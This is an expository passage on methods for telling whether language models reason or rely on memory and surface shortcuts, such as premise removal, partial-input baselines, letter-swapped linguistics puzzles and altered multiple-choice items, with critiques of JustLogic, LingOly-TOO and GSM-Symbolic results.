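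The researchers tested whether such a feature merely tracks the style of step-by-step text. They asked Llama 3.1 8B to restate problems using words such as "First" and "Therefore" without doing any calculation. The main feature found in that model was less active during these restatements than during direct answers, so it responds to more than style. Amplifying it during a direct-answer prompt raised accuracy on GSM8K from 24.5% to 73.3%, but also lengthened the average reply from 17 to 83 tokens. The feature seems to prompt the model to start writing out its reasoning, which makes it a poor tool for measuring what the model can do without writing.

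The main problem for comparing benchmarks is that the researchers tuned the strength of the suppression separately for each dataset. Scores fell 49 points on GSM8K and 36 on the BIG-Bench Hard task, but the difference may reflect the settings as much as the tests. A fair comparison would need the same strength on both benchmarks, just as a comparison based on instructions needs equal compliance.

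## Removing the premises from five logic benchmarks

Removing the premises changes the question instead of the model, so it needs no access to the model's weights and works even if the model reasons when told not to. Any remaining accuracy above chance must come from prior knowledge or a shortcut.

In *JustLogic*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran this test on five logic benchmarks, including one they had built to pass it. Their benchmark passed, but it contains a shortcut that the test missed.

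### The test and its results

A normal item gives the model a context C (the premises), a question Q and a set of answer options O, from which it must find the answer A. Premise removal changes the task from

(C, Q, O) → A

to

(Q, O) → A.

If the premises are necessary and each question has m options, removing the premises should reduce accuracy to about 1/m. Chen and colleagues treat accuracy above or below that level as a sign that prior knowledge influenced the answers.

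They prompted the model to "use the knowledge you currently have to answer as accurately as possible." They listed the options, gave 5 to 10 examples to show the format, and then asked, for instance, whether the statement "Doors are solids" is true, false or uncertain. The original prompt also included a sentence saying that each answer should appear about equally often. Chen and colleagues later repeated the test without that sentence.

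The answer to each JustLogic, FOLIO or ProofWriter item is true, false or uncertain. LogiQA 2.0 has four options per question. Each CLUTRR item has a short story about a family and a question about how two of its members are related, with 16 possible relations. The last two columns show the absolute gap from chance, in points, when the prompt didn't ask for equal numbers.

| Benchmark | Chance | GPT-4 | Llama 3 70B | Gap, GPT-4, changed prompt | Gap, Llama, changed prompt |
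|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA 2.0 | 25.0% | 52.1% | 48.3% | 25.4 | 25.0 |
| FOLIO | 33.3% | 40.0% | 43.3% | 9.6 | 8.1 |
| ProofWriter | 33.3% | 37.0% | 24.7% | 2.7 | 4.6 |
| CLUTRR | 6.3% | 8.3% | 11.7% | 0.7 | 9.7 |
| JustLogic | 33.3% | 33.7% | 39.0% | 2.7 | 4.4 |

LogiQA 2.0 clearly fails the test with both models and both prompts. In a separate experiment, GPT-4o scored 64.5% on it with the premises and chain-of-thought. The score without premises comes from GPT-4, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a model can get about 69% of the above-chance accuracy (27.1 of 39.5 points) without reading the premises. The same calculation for FOLIO gives 16%.

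The FOLIO result also helps explain how models in the 2024 experiments by Sprague and colleagues answered 58% of FOLIO questions correctly without written reasoning. If GPT-4 gets only 40% without the premises, prior knowledge probably explains little of the 58%. The models must have used the premises, either through latent reasoning or through a shortcut that involves them.

The smaller gaps are harder to interpret. On 200 questions, a score of 40% would be only about two standard errors above a chance level of 33.3%. If some answers are correct more often than others, a model that favors one answer could also score above or below chance. Chen and colleagues suggest that Llama's low score on ProofWriter may reflect a bias against statements that match reality. But a typical ProofWriter question is whether a made-up character called Gary is not red, and there are no facts about him to match.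 It seems at least as likely that Llama favored one of the answers that are less often correct.

### Truth in the world and truth in the argument

JustLogic is designed to make knowledge of the world useless. A program first builds an argument out of seven valid forms, such as modus ponens. It then fills the argument with sentences drawn at random from a database of about a million general statements. One item has these premises, slightly simplified:

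- Either relics are artifacts or dogs can bark.
- If relics are artifacts, then fertilizers contain phosphorus.
- If dogs can bark, then fertilizers contain phosphorus.

The statement "Fertilizers contain phosphorus" is true in this argument because it follows no matter which half of the first premise holds. It is also true in the real world, but the program doesn't check that. In another item, the premises imply that the statement "Doors are solids" is false, so a model that relies on its knowledge will incorrectly answer "true".

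People who write logic questions tend to make the right answers agree with the facts. One question in FOLIO is whether the United States won the most medals at the last summer Olympics, and many models can answer it from memory.

But JustLogic doesn't completely separate the two kinds of truth. The sentences in the database are supposed to be true, so a plain statement is usually true in the world and a negated one is usually false. The program negates only 30% of the conclusions it generates. When the right answer is "true", the question is about the conclusion itself, which is usually a plain statement, and when the right answer is "false", it is about the opposite, which is usually negated.

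Chen and colleagues' figures imply that calling plain statements true and negated ones false is correct for about 72% of the items whose answer is true or false. A model that judged statements by the facts would do about as well on those items, and would score about 47% overall even if it never answered "uncertain".

It is unclear why GPT-4 got no such benefit. Llama's score of 39.0% may reflect some of that benefit. Chen and colleagues attribute the score to Llama using prior knowledge despite instructions not to, but the prompt for this test told it to use what it knew.

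### Hypothesis-only baselines

Researchers have been removing parts of questions since well before chain-of-thought. In natural language inference, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open ("neutral"). A hypothesis-only baseline is a model that sees only the hypothesis. It is one kind of partial-input baseline, which is a model that sees only part of each item.

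Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on only the hypotheses from SNLI, a set of about 570,000 sentence pairs. The classifier got 67% right, while always giving the most common answer would have scored 34%. It could do this because the crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses, one for each answer to an image caption, often used the same few methods. A common way to write a contradiction was to use negation. For a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks, the contradiction was "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." The classifier could therefore learn to associate words such as "nobody" and "never" with contradiction.

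Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, tested ten such datasets with a model given only the hypothesis. The model did better than always guessing the most common answer on six of them, and on one it beat the best published result. They distinguish using knowledge of the world, which may be a legitimate part of understanding language, from using statistical quirks of the dataset, which is not. A high score without the premise doesn't show which of these a model did.

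Hypotheses written by language models have quirks too. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers also do well on them. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses worked better on other models' hypotheses than on SNLI, which suggests that different models produce some of the same quirks.

### ReClor and the original LogiQA

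*ReClor* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) used a partial-input baseline to divide its logic benchmark in two. The questions come mostly from the LSAT and the GMAT, the admission test for business schools. Yu and colleagues trained five models on the answer options alone, each with four random seeds. On the 1,000 test questions, they averaged 42% to 43%, where chance is 25%.

A question went into the easy set if at least one of the five models got it right in all four runs. The chance of guessing one question right four times in a row is (1/4)⁴, or 0.4%, so a model guessing at random would add only about four of the 1,000 questions to the easy set. The easy set had 440 questions, leaving 560 in the hard set.

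| Who answered | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (large), options only | 69.5% | 22.5% |
| RoBERTa (large), full question | 75.5% | 40.0% |
| Graduate students, full question | 57.1% | 67.2% |

RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, gained 6 points on the easy set from seeing the whole question, but 17.5 on the hard set. It therefore used the passage to some extent, even though it scored poorly on the hard set. The students answered only 100 questions in total, so the difference between their two scores may be noise.

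These results also matter for Ku's LSAT study. If a trained model can answer many LSAT questions from the options alone, a current model may be able to as well, and it would not need a thinking trace for those questions. Yu and colleagues randomly deleted one wrong option from each question, so the cues in the original five-option versions may differ somewhat.

LogiQA did better on this kind of test in 2020 than it did later. In *LogiQA*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2020) removed the passage, and RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 35.3% to 28.9%. They concluded that the dataset had no strong bias. But RoBERTa could barely do the task even with the passage, scoring 10.3 points above chance, and it kept 3.9 of those points (38%) without it. GPT-4 did much better without the premises on LogiQA 2.0, perhaps because it knows far more about the world, although the two versions of the benchmark also differ.

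One of the original LogiQA questions shows how this could happen. The passage says that David supervises Jack, Jack supervises Mark, and David earns more than Jack. The model must choose what follows:

- Jack earns more than Mark.
- David earns the same as Mark.
- One employee supervises someone who earns more.
- One employee supervises someone who earns less.

The last option is correct. It is also the easiest to believe without the passage, because supervisors usually earn more than the people they supervise and the option makes only a weak claim.

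A model might also work out what the missing text probably said. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* describes models that infer a missing question from its options and then solve it, and recommends reading reasoning traces to distinguish this from shallow guessing. GPT-4's 52.1% on LogiQA 2.0 could include answers reached by inference, by guessing, and by memorizing published exams.

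### Passing the test doesn't rule out shortcuts

In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) showed that a dataset can contain a trivial shortcut that no partial-input baseline can find. They added one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis. A with B meant that the premise implied the hypothesis, A with F meant a contradiction, and A with D meant neutral. They assigned the other combinations so that no single code word gave away the answer. A model that saw only one sentence would do no better than chance, while a model that saw both could score 100% without understanding either.

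A milder version appeared in real data. A model that saw only the hypotheses in SNLI scored 70.1%. Adding the last noun of the premise raised the score to 74.6% and corrected 15% of the hypothesis-only model's errors. For example, adding "camera" led the model to label "The young boy is crying" a contradiction, probably because children in the training captions usually smile at cameras.

JustLogic has a shortcut of this kind. If the right answer is "true" or "false", the statement is the argument's conclusion or its opposite, so its wording appears somewhere in the premises. If the right answer is "uncertain", the program takes the statement from outside the argument. A simple rule can answer "uncertain" when the statement's wording is missing from the premises, and otherwise "false" if the statement is negated and "true" if it isn't. Chen and colleagues report that this rule scores 79.6%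 without any deduction, which is higher than seven of the ten models they tested.

Reaching 79.6% requires access to the symbols that the program used to build each argument. A version that compares only the words, as a model would have to, scores 71.8%. The cue is still strong because the longest run of words shared by the statement and the premises averages about 10 words in true and false items and 2.5 in uncertain ones.

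Removing the premises also removes this cue, so GPT-4 could not have used it in the test. But another cue remains in JustLogic's statements. The program usually puts true and false statements into a phrase such as "The claim that … holds true", but does this for only 38% of uncertain ones.

| Method | Sees the premises? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, prompted to use its knowledge | no | 33.7% |
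| Classifier trained on statements | no | 63.2% |
| Rule based on the statement's phrasing | no | 66.4% |
| Overlap rule, words only | yes | 71.8% |
| Overlap rule, with the program's symbols | yes | 79.6% |

JustLogic passes the premise-removal test with GPT-4 but clearly fails a classic partial-input baseline. Feng and colleagues describe the classic procedure as training a new model from scratch on the reduced items, which lets it learn patterns that recur across thousands of them. GPT-4 received at most ten examples and a prompt that directed it to facts about the world. Chen and colleagues' version is therefore a reasonable test for prior knowledge but a weak one for shortcuts. To rule out both, an evaluator needs to prompt a model that has broad world knowledge and also train a classifier on the reduced items.

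Chen, Zhang and Tao (2025) wrote in their abstract that JustLogic ensures "that only deductive reasoning is used to answer questions". In the current version, they claim only that it substantially reduces the advantage of prior knowledge, and they list the surface cues among its limitations.

### A shortcut that exists may go unused

Failing a partial-input test doesn't show that models use the shortcut when they have the full question. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested this in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They chose items that a simple model had answered correctly, mostly ones likely to contain a cue, and changed the right answer by editing the premise but not the hypothesis.

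In one item, the hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. In the original premise, she walks an ox in a green field. In the edited premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara. Any cue in the hypothesis still points to "contradiction", but the right answer is now that the premise implies the hypothesis.

A RoBERTa model trained on ordinary SNLI data, which contains the cues, got 73% of the 300 edited SNLI items right, compared with 91% on the unedited test. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that models trained on such data can still learn to use the premise. The result was less consistent than they suggest, since accuracy was only 42% on the 50 items whose answer changed from neutral to implied.

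Chen and colleagues tested whether models use the JustLogic shortcut by rescoring them on the items that the overlap rule gets wrong. All scores below are percentages, and the models' scores are from chain-of-thought prompts.

| | All items | True and false items | Items the rule gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 88.8 | 85.1 | 83.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80.9 | 74.2 | 66.2 |
| GPT-4o | 65.6 | 51.0 | 55.1 |
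| Llama 3 70B | 64.6 | 47.6 | 49.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.8 | 29.0 | 43.5 |
| Human participants | 73.0 | 67.9 | 77.8 |

They conclude that the shortcut inflates weaker models' scores substantially and GPT-5.5's very little. But judging by the rule's error rates, about 90% of the items it gets wrong have the answer "true" or "false", and every model scored lower on these than on "uncertain" items. The last two columns give a fairer comparison. GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o-mini did slightly or much better on the items the rule gets wrong than on "true" and "false" items in general, so there is little reason to think they used negation to choose between those two answers. DeepSeek R1 did 8 points worse, but it answered only 350 items, and the rule gets only about 70 of those wrong.

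Models may still use the overlap in wording to recognise uncertain items. GPT-4o-mini was right on 94% of the uncertain items and only 25% of the true ones. Only about 20 uncertain items break the overlap rule, too few to test whether models rely on it. In another control, Chen and colleagues gave each statement the premises from a different item, and GPT-4o-mini answered "uncertain" every time. A model that reasoned correctly would give the same answer as one that only looked for matching words.

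A better test would change the cue and keep the right answer the same. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), which examines models that look for errors in an AI agent's work, does this by moving a cue while leaving the error in place, so only the cue can explain a changed answer. In JustLogic, an evaluator could take an item about whether rivers carry sediment, where the right answer is "uncertain", and add the premise "If violins are edible, then rivers carry sediment." The wording now appears in the premises, but the right answer is still "uncertain" if nothing else implies that violins are edible. A model that switched to "true" would be relying on the wording or making a mistake in logic. A matched item with an unrelated premise of the same length would help tell these apart.

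### The gain from chain-of-thought on JustLogic

Chen and colleagues also report how four models without built-in reasoning did with different prompts. Few-shot prompts contain solved examples, and zero-shot prompts contain none.

| Model | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Chain-of-thought | Gain over zero-shot | Gain over few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.8% | 58.3% | 65.6% | 11.8 | 7.3 |
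| GPT-4o-mini | 53.0% | 54.7% | 51.8% | −1.2 | −2.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 53.1% | 57.8% | 64.6% | 11.5 | 6.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 49.8% | 41.8% | 57.8% | 8.0 | 16.0 |

These gains resemble the drops from a reasoning ablation, except that the zero-shot prompt didn't forbid the model from writing out its reasoning before answering. Like the other prompts, it told the model to "perform logical reasoning with propositional logic", listed the seven argument forms, and limited the final answer to three options. Without a check for written reasoning in the zero-shot responses, the gains may understate how much reasoning helps.

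The chain-of-thought prompts included three examples, so the gain over zero-shot mixes the effect of reasoning with the effect of examples. The few-shot prompts also had three examples, which makes them a better baseline. Using that baseline cuts GPT-4o's gain from 11.8 points to 7.3 and doubles Llama 3 8B's from 8 to 16.

Even a properly measured drop on JustLogic would be hard to interpret while the shortcut remains. The overlap rule gets 71.8% from words alone, which is higher than every score in the table. Writing out the premises might help a model deduce the answer, but it might also help the model notice whether the statement appears among them. To rule out the second explanation, Chen and colleagues would have to draw the uncertain statements from the premises' wording and phrase them like the others. They say that changing only the source of the statements would remove the overlap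 but leave the cue in the phrasing.

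## Rewriting problems so that remembered answers no longer help

Removing the premises doesn't show how a model answers when it has them. Another approach keeps the premises but rewrites the problem so that remembered facts and answers no longer fit. If the rewritten problem needs the same inference, a model that relied on inference should score about the same as before, and a lower score suggests that it relied on memory. This holds only if the rewriting changed nothing else, which is hard to ensure.

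### The same puzzle in a new spelling

Linguistics olympiads are school competitions in which students solve puzzles about unfamiliar languages. A puzzle gives some words or sentences with their translations, and the solver works out the rules and uses them to translate something new. The puzzle contains everything the solver needs, but a model may already know the language. Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LingOly-TOO*, give the example of Welsh, which GPT-5 can translate without the puzzle.

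The researchers took 82 puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad and swapped the letters of the puzzle language in the examples, questions and answers. Most puzzles have six rewritten versions with different swaps, for a total of 6,995 questions including the originals. The researchers also removed language names and other clues to the language's identity. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the answer key exactly.

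One puzzle is about Turkish. The original words below come from *Türkış Delıt*, a puzzle sheet from the North American contest NACLO, and the rewritten ones come from the *LingOly* documentation page of Inspect Evals, a library of AI tests.

| English | Turkish | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| candlemaker | mumcu | rürgü |
| forester | ormancı | ömrelgi |
| fisherman | balıkçı | zeniçki |

The rewrite replaces each letter consistently, so m always becomes r and c always becomes g. In this problem, the Turkish ending for an occupation is -cu, -cı or -çı. Its vowel depends on the last vowel of the stem, and its consonant on the last consonant. The rewritten endings -gü, -gi and -ki follow the same pattern. A model trained on Turkish can produce "balıkçı" from memory, but "zeniçki" almost certainly never appeared in its training data.

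Turkish has pairs of similar-sounding vowels (a with ı, e with i, o with u, ö with ü) that take the same vowel in the ending. Random swaps would have ruined this puzzle by splitting the pairs and making the rule look arbitrary. The swaps therefore kept each pair together, and here a and ı became e and i. Khouja and colleagues wrote separate swapping rules for every puzzle and left names and helpful loanwords unchanged. Two medallists from the international olympiad checked a sample and found that the same steps still led to the answers.

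### How far scores fell

The best models scored about 59% on the original puzzles, and none scored above 48% on the rewritten ones. Three weaker models had larger relative losses, according to the benchmark's leaderboard scores as listed by Inspect Evals.

| Model | Original | Rewritten | Fall in points | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31.4% | 15.6% | 15.8 | 50% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 25.0% | 12.2% | 12.8 | 51% |
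| Phi-4 | 18.1% | 11.0% | 7.1 | 39% |

Inspect Evals ran the same three models again and got similar falls of 16.2, 10.6 and 6.9 points. In the run that Khouja and colleagues describe, o3-mini used up its token limit and left 1,208 of the 6,995 answers blank. If the rewritten puzzles took more tokens to solve, blank answers could explain part of o3-mini's fall.

The 48% figure is for GPT-5, a model from August 2025, and is a poor guide to current models. In *The IOL-AI Challenge*, Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues (2026) tested 15 large and mid-size models on unseen puzzles from the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad. The olympiad's jury gave Claude Opus 4.8 a score equivalent to a gold medal. New puzzles rule out remembered answers without any rewriting. Sánchez and colleagues found that the leading models may still have known something about some of the languages, but that this did not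 significantly help them.

### Removing the context

A drop in scores after rewriting doesn't prove that the original scores relied on memory. The benchmark's developers tested this more directly by removing the context, the examples from which a solver infers the rules, just as premise removal does on deduction benchmarks. Without the examples, o1-preview still scored about 7% in the original spelling but under 1% in the rewritten one.

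Together, the two changes give four conditions, which differ in how a model could reach a right answer.

| | Original spelling | Rewritten spelling |
|---|---|---|
| With context | inference, recall or both | inference |
| Without context | recall or guessing | guessing |

Guessing should work about equally well in both spellings, so the difference between 7% and under 1% is a rough measure of recall. The difference between the two rewritten conditions shows how much the examples contributed. An earlier version of *LingOly-TOO* (Khouja, Korgul and colleagues, 2025) reports that o1-preview scored 32% on the rewritten puzzles with the context. Almost all of those right answers therefore depended on the examples.

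A solver could still take shortcuts that use the examples, such as copying a word that looks relevant. Exact-match scoring limits how much this can help. In one question, the solver must translate "your (plural) iguana" into Ulwa, a language of Nicaragua. The examples include *kahma*, "iguana", and the right answer is *kahmanama*. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote *kahmana*, which would have earned most of the marks under partial scoring.

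The 2026 paper repeats the control with two other models. Without context, GPT-4o scored 8% with the original spelling and 2% with the rewritten spelling, and Llama 3.3 70B scored 5% and 3%. On the 72% of answers that are hardest to guess (those that aren't numbers, single characters or yes-or-no answers), GPT-4o scored 7% and 1%. For example, it correctly translated "A doctor went to Wales" into Welsh with nothing to infer the translation from.

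For GPT-4o, recall without context accounts for about 6 points, while rewriting the problems lowered its score with context by about 16. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different numbers of rewritten versions. The other 10 points could come from knowledge that helps only in combination with the examples, since a model that has partly learned a language may need only a few hints. They could also come from the new spelling making the puzzles harder.

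Scores without context also depend heavily on how the evaluator runs the test. On the original LingOly benchmark, the source of LingOly-TOO's puzzles, GPT-4o scored 25.1% without context in the benchmark's paper but 13.6% when Inspect Evals ran it.

Majmudar and Filatova (2026), in *Load-Bearing Context*, remove a single example instead of all of them. In a puzzle about Pali, an ancient Indian language, only one example contains *hoti* ("is"), a word needed for two of the questions. Majmudar and Filatova found at least one such example in 46 of 53 UK puzzles. Even when told to abstain if the information was insufficient, three leading models rarely did so after the deletion, and they often answered correctly.

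Those answers could come from memory or inference. Majmudar and Filatova count a word as lost when its exact form no longer appears, although a solver may be able to build it from related words. An evaluator could distinguish memory from inference by deleting the same example from a rewritten puzzle. Remembering the Pali would not help there, but a model could still build the word from related forms.

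Rewriting the problems also makes it easier to interpret a comparison of scores with and without reasoning. A model can give remembered answers without reasoning, so recall makes the drop in its score smaller. On the rewritten puzzles, where recall contributes little, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 44% with thinking on and 30% with it off. The standard prompt told models to reply with only the answers, so the 30% is close to what the model would score if told to answer without reasoning first. The 14-point drop is good evidence that written reasoning helped with inference.

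### What else the new spelling changes

Scores fell most for widely spoken languages, by 59 points on the Finnish and Japanese puzzles and 57 on the Italian one. In the 2025 version of the study, scores on the original puzzles were higher for languages with more speakers, but scores on the rewritten puzzles had no clear relationship with the number of speakers. One would expect both results if knowledge of the language had been helping models with the original puzzles.

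Memory of the puzzles themselves can't be the whole explanation, because scores also fell on five UK puzzles from 2025 that were still unpublished. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 25% to 15%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking from 25% to 20%, GPT-4o from 16% to 9%, and o3-mini at high effort from 10% to 8%. With so few puzzles, the differences between models mean little.

Scores may also fall because the rewritten puzzles are harder to read. Khouja and colleagues gave six easy puzzles to 172 people who spoke only English, half of them in the original spelling and half in the new one. The average score was 21.7% with the original spelling and 16.0% with the new one. The participants didn't know the languages, so they had little to remember, although a few Latin words in one puzzle resemble English ones. The researchers suggest that the new spellings looked less natural and discouraged people from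 trying.

After adjusting for which puzzles people received, their scores fell by 5.8 points with a standard error of 3.1, so the 95% interval runs from about 0 to 12. The paper gives two figures for models on the same six puzzles, a fall of 8.6 points in the main text and 12.8 in an appendix, presumably for different sets of models. If models find strange spelling as hard as people do, the spelling could explain anywhere from none to nearly all of their fall. Khouja and colleagues say that reasoning models fell about as much as people did, so memory may have given those models no advantage on these six puzzles. But the puzzles were about obscure languages and dialects, so the result doesn't extend to Finnish or Japanese.

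Unfamiliar tokens are harder to rule out as an explanation. A model's tokens reflect ordinary spelling, so swapping letters splits words into unusual tokens. To test whether this mattered, the researchers changed how Aya 23 35B, a multilingual model, tokenized the puzzle language.

| How the model read the words | Original | Rewritten | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normally | 8.7% | 5.0% | 3.7 |
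| With a dash between characters | 5.1% | 4.5% | 0.6 |
| One character at a time | 5.3% | 3.5% | 1.8 |

They conclude that tokens alone don't explain the fall, because neither change improved the scores. But when the tokens were unusual in both spellings, the fall shrank by half or more, which suggests that familiar tokens were part of the original puzzles' advantage. This explanation may not be separate from memory, since a model probably needs familiar tokens to recognise a language it knows. Every score was below 9%, so the experiment can't settle the question.

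### Checking that an irrelevant sentence is irrelevant

Rewriting can also change what the right answer is. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned GSM8K questions into templates with replaceable names and numbers. For one test, they added a sentence with a number that was supposed to be irrelevant to the answer. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.0%, and the largest fall for any model was 65%. The researchers took these drops as a sign that models match patterns instead of reasoning.

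A re-test in March 2026 examined the added sentences more closely.

1. The researchers took 1,000 *GSM-Symbolic* questions, ten from each of 100 templates.
2. Apple had not released its questions with irrelevant sentences, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a new sentence for each question. They could use 945 of these.
3. GPT-5.5 judged whether each sentence was truly irrelevant, ambiguous or relevant. Only 117 passed as truly irrelevant.
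4. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered the questions with chain-of-thought and eight worked examples, as in the original study.

One sentence that passed was about unpaid days off in a month before the one in the question. One that failed was about a review that changed three of a basketball player's baskets from three points to two, so a careful solver might well change the total.

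Before filtering, accuracy fell almost as much as in the original study. On the 117 questions that passed, it fell by 0 to 2 points, and no fall was distinguishable from zero. The result was the same when Claude Opus did the filtering, although Opus kept 36% of the sentences instead of 12%. Progress in AI can't explain the difference for GPT-4o, because the re-test used the version that was current when *GSM-Symbolic* came out. Most of the fall seems to have come from models using information that might have mattered.

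The re-test is too small to rule out a slight effect. If 5% of the answers to the 117 questions changed, the standard error would be about 2 points and the 95% confidence interval would be about ±4 points. The filter may also have removed the most distracting sentences along with the misleading ones, since sentences closely tied to the problem are both more distracting and harder to dismiss.

Another weakness is that the auditors are language models. They may label as ambiguous whatever confuses language models, in which case the filter would remove real failures. The two auditors also agreed only weakly (0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A better filter would use human judges who had not seen the models' answers, ideally working from Apple's own sentences.

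### Making "none of the others" the right answer

Multiple-choice questions allow a simpler change. Suppose a question asks for the capital of Australia and offers Sydney, Melbourne, Canberra and Perth. The evaluator replaces "Canberra" with "None of the others", which becomes the right answer. A model that had only learned to associate the question with "Canberra" can no longer choose that answer.

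Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, made this change to MMLU and to a private set of Spanish university entrance questions. Models lost on average 57% of their score on MMLU and 50% on the private set, with individual losses between 10% and 93%. The most accurate model was o3-mini, but another model lost less of its score.

The private set is a useful control because models are unlikely to have seen its questions. Their scores still fell nearly as much on it as on MMLU, so remembering test questions can explain only a small part of the loss, perhaps the 7-point difference between the two sets.

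The change also makes the task harder. A model can often recognise the best option with partial knowledge, but to choose "none of the others" it has to rule out every other option. Models may also be biased against "none of the others" because such options are seldom correct in the exams they were trained on. An evaluator could measure that bias by adding the option to questions where it is wrong and comparing how often models choose it.

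### Trivial versions of famous puzzles

For the Unpuzzles dataset, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, rewrote well-known puzzles so that the answer became obvious. Remembering the original solution then misleads the model. An invented example is a farmer who must ferry a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that now has room for all of them. The answer is one trip, but a model that recalls the famous solution may list seven crossings.

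Models solved the original puzzles well but tended to fail the trivial versions, and their errors often followed the original solutions. The failures are unlikely to come from harder text, since the trivial versions are about as long as the originals and use almost the same words. Malek and colleagues also wrote versions that kept the trivial logic but described a different situation. Models could solve these, so the trivial logic was not too hard for them.

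The models may have taken the changed detail for a mistake and answered the famous puzzle they thought was meant. A helpful reader might do the same, but the answer key accepts only the literal reading. An evaluator could test this explanation by adding a sentence saying that the wording is intentional. If a model then answered "one trip", it had noticed the change the first time and assumed an error. If it still listed seven crossings, it was probably repeating the remembered solution despite the changed wording.
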